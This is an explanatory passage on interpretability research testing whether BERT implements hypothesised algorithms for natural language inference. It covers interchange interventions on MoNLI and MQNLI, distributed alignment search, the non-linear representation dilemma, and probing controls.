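If the vector carries the relation between the nouns, the later layers will proceed as if the premise's noun were more specific. "Not" reverses this, so the answer should change from "entailment" to "neutral". If the vector instead carries the finished answer, and the pugs pair contains no "not", the swap should leave BERT's answer unchanged, because the answer to the pugs pair is also "entailment". The test can therefore show which of the two the vector carries. When two pairs have the same relation between their nouns, the swap should change nothing if BERT follows the algorithm.

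After trials at all 36 places, Geiger and colleagues chose the most promising one, the hypothesis's noun in the third layer, and made about seven million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of MoNLI items. They then searched for sets of items within which every swap, in both directions, gave the answer that the algorithm predicted. They found four non-overlapping sets, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 items. In the largest set, all 9,506 swaps between different items succeeded. But the four sets together cover only 245 items, or 9% of MoNLI, and the success rate inside them is perfect because the researchers selected them that way.

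If every swap gave a random answer, the expected number of sets with more than 20 items would be below one hundred-millionth, but this is a weak baseline because swaps between similar items are likely to turn out alike. The set of 98 involves only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in MoNLI, which the researchers read as a sign of a coherent area of meaning. They used a quick search and a single location, so the true extent of the algorithm may be larger. "Partially" in their title is fair, because this BERT computes a relation between nouns and then applies negation to it for some families of words.

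### Sentences with several quantifiers

The 2021 study extended the method to MQNLI, whose sentences combine quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs. One item pairs "Every baker eats no bread" with "No angry baker eats no bread", a contradiction. An algorithm labels each item by working up a tree. It compares matching words in the two sentences, then combines the results into relations between phrases, such as "odd idea" and "idea", and finally between the whole sentences.

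The researchers trained two models on about 500,000 items and tested them on combinations absent from the training set. BERT scored 88.5%, and a BiLSTM that read the two sentences joined together scored 46.3%. They then took 1,000 items, made all one million possible swaps for each step of the algorithm and each candidate location, and looked for sets of items in which every swap succeeded. For almost every step, they found a substantial set for BERT and much smaller ones for the BiLSTM.

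For the relation between the objects' noun phrases, the best location was BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the premise's adjective. Probes found the relation at nearly every location tested, and subtracting the control task's accuracy made little difference, but swaps succeeded at only a few locations. BERT therefore did not use the relation from most of the locations where a probe could read it.

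The experiment tested each step of the algorithm separately, so the results do not show that BERT carries out the entire tree on any one item. The training data also included labels for phrases, which in effect taught BERT the intermediate steps. Without those labels, BERT scored only 54.5%. SNLI and MultiNLI label only whole sentence pairs, so training on them does much less to encourage such steps.

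Even phrase labels may not be enough to produce a particular internal structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trained BERT on MQNLI in two ways. One added examples built from the algorithm, and the other trained the model to give the algorithm's predicted answers when its internal states were swapped. With the added examples, accuracy on the labels was consistently excellent, but success on swaps was very low. Training on swaps gave near-perfect results on both, provided the chosen state was in the sixth layer or later. This is the most direct evidence against inferring structure from accuracy, because both versions were accurate but only one had the structure.

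All these interventions concern sentence-pair models. BERT can compute the relation between "plants" and "flowers" in its third layer because it receives both words as input. An encoder like InferSent processes the premise alone, so its vector for that sentence can't contain the relation. Only the classifier on top could compute it. An equivalent test would exchange part of one sentence's vector, such as the part that carries "not", and check whether the classifier's answer changed as the algorithm requires.

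### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Swapping a whole vector works only if the vector encodes one variable at a time. Later researchers therefore learn a mapping first. In distributed alignment search, they train a rotation of a layer's vector that places the hypothesised variable in certain coordinates, then swap those coordinates and rotate back. They report how often swaps on new inputs give the answer the algorithm predicts.

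A rotation is a linear mapping, but the method's definition does not require the mapping to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any invertible mapping is allowed, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The important conditions are that each layer's state still identifies the input and that, for every possible answer, some state of that layer would produce it.

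MoNLI illustrates the idea behind the proof. If a vector identifies its input, a sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the pair about plants and flowers, compute the relation between the nouns, and select a state that makes BERT output "neutral". The swap would then succeed because of computation in the mapping rather than in BERT.

Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With a flexible mapping, models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task on 100% of swaps, even though they cannot do the task. A small network with random weights exceeded 80% on a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal.

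One reply is to allow only linear mappings. In the same experiments, linear mappings matched almost perfectly only in the fully trained language model, and their success rose with the model's ability to do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) ties the question to which operations on a network should count as evidence, and observes that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a variable in non-linear form. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such variables, and researchers who search mostly with linear tools are unlikely to find them in larger models.

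Another reply is that the mapping may not generalize to new data. Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem proves only that a mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. The proof relies on complete knowledge of the network and the inputs, which they call an extreme form of overfitting. This weakens the theorem as a practical objection, but not the experiments, which scored the learned mappings on inputs held out from training.

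The same dispute arose over probes, because a more powerful classifier could always find more. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argued that researchers should weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and the same could apply to mappings. Control tasks also carry over. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which of a language model's hidden states will recover the right answer when transplanted. Earlier states in a chain of reasoning recover it more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes at the layers they focused on beat their controls, so the probes had found something besides position.

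The theorem largely does not apply to the MoNLI and MQNLI experiments, because Geiger and colleagues moved vectors unchanged and learned no mapping. They could still choose the location and, more importantly, search for sets of items where every swap succeeds. A stricter test would use half of MoNLI to identify which families of nouns follow the algorithm, then count successful swaps among items from those families in the other half.
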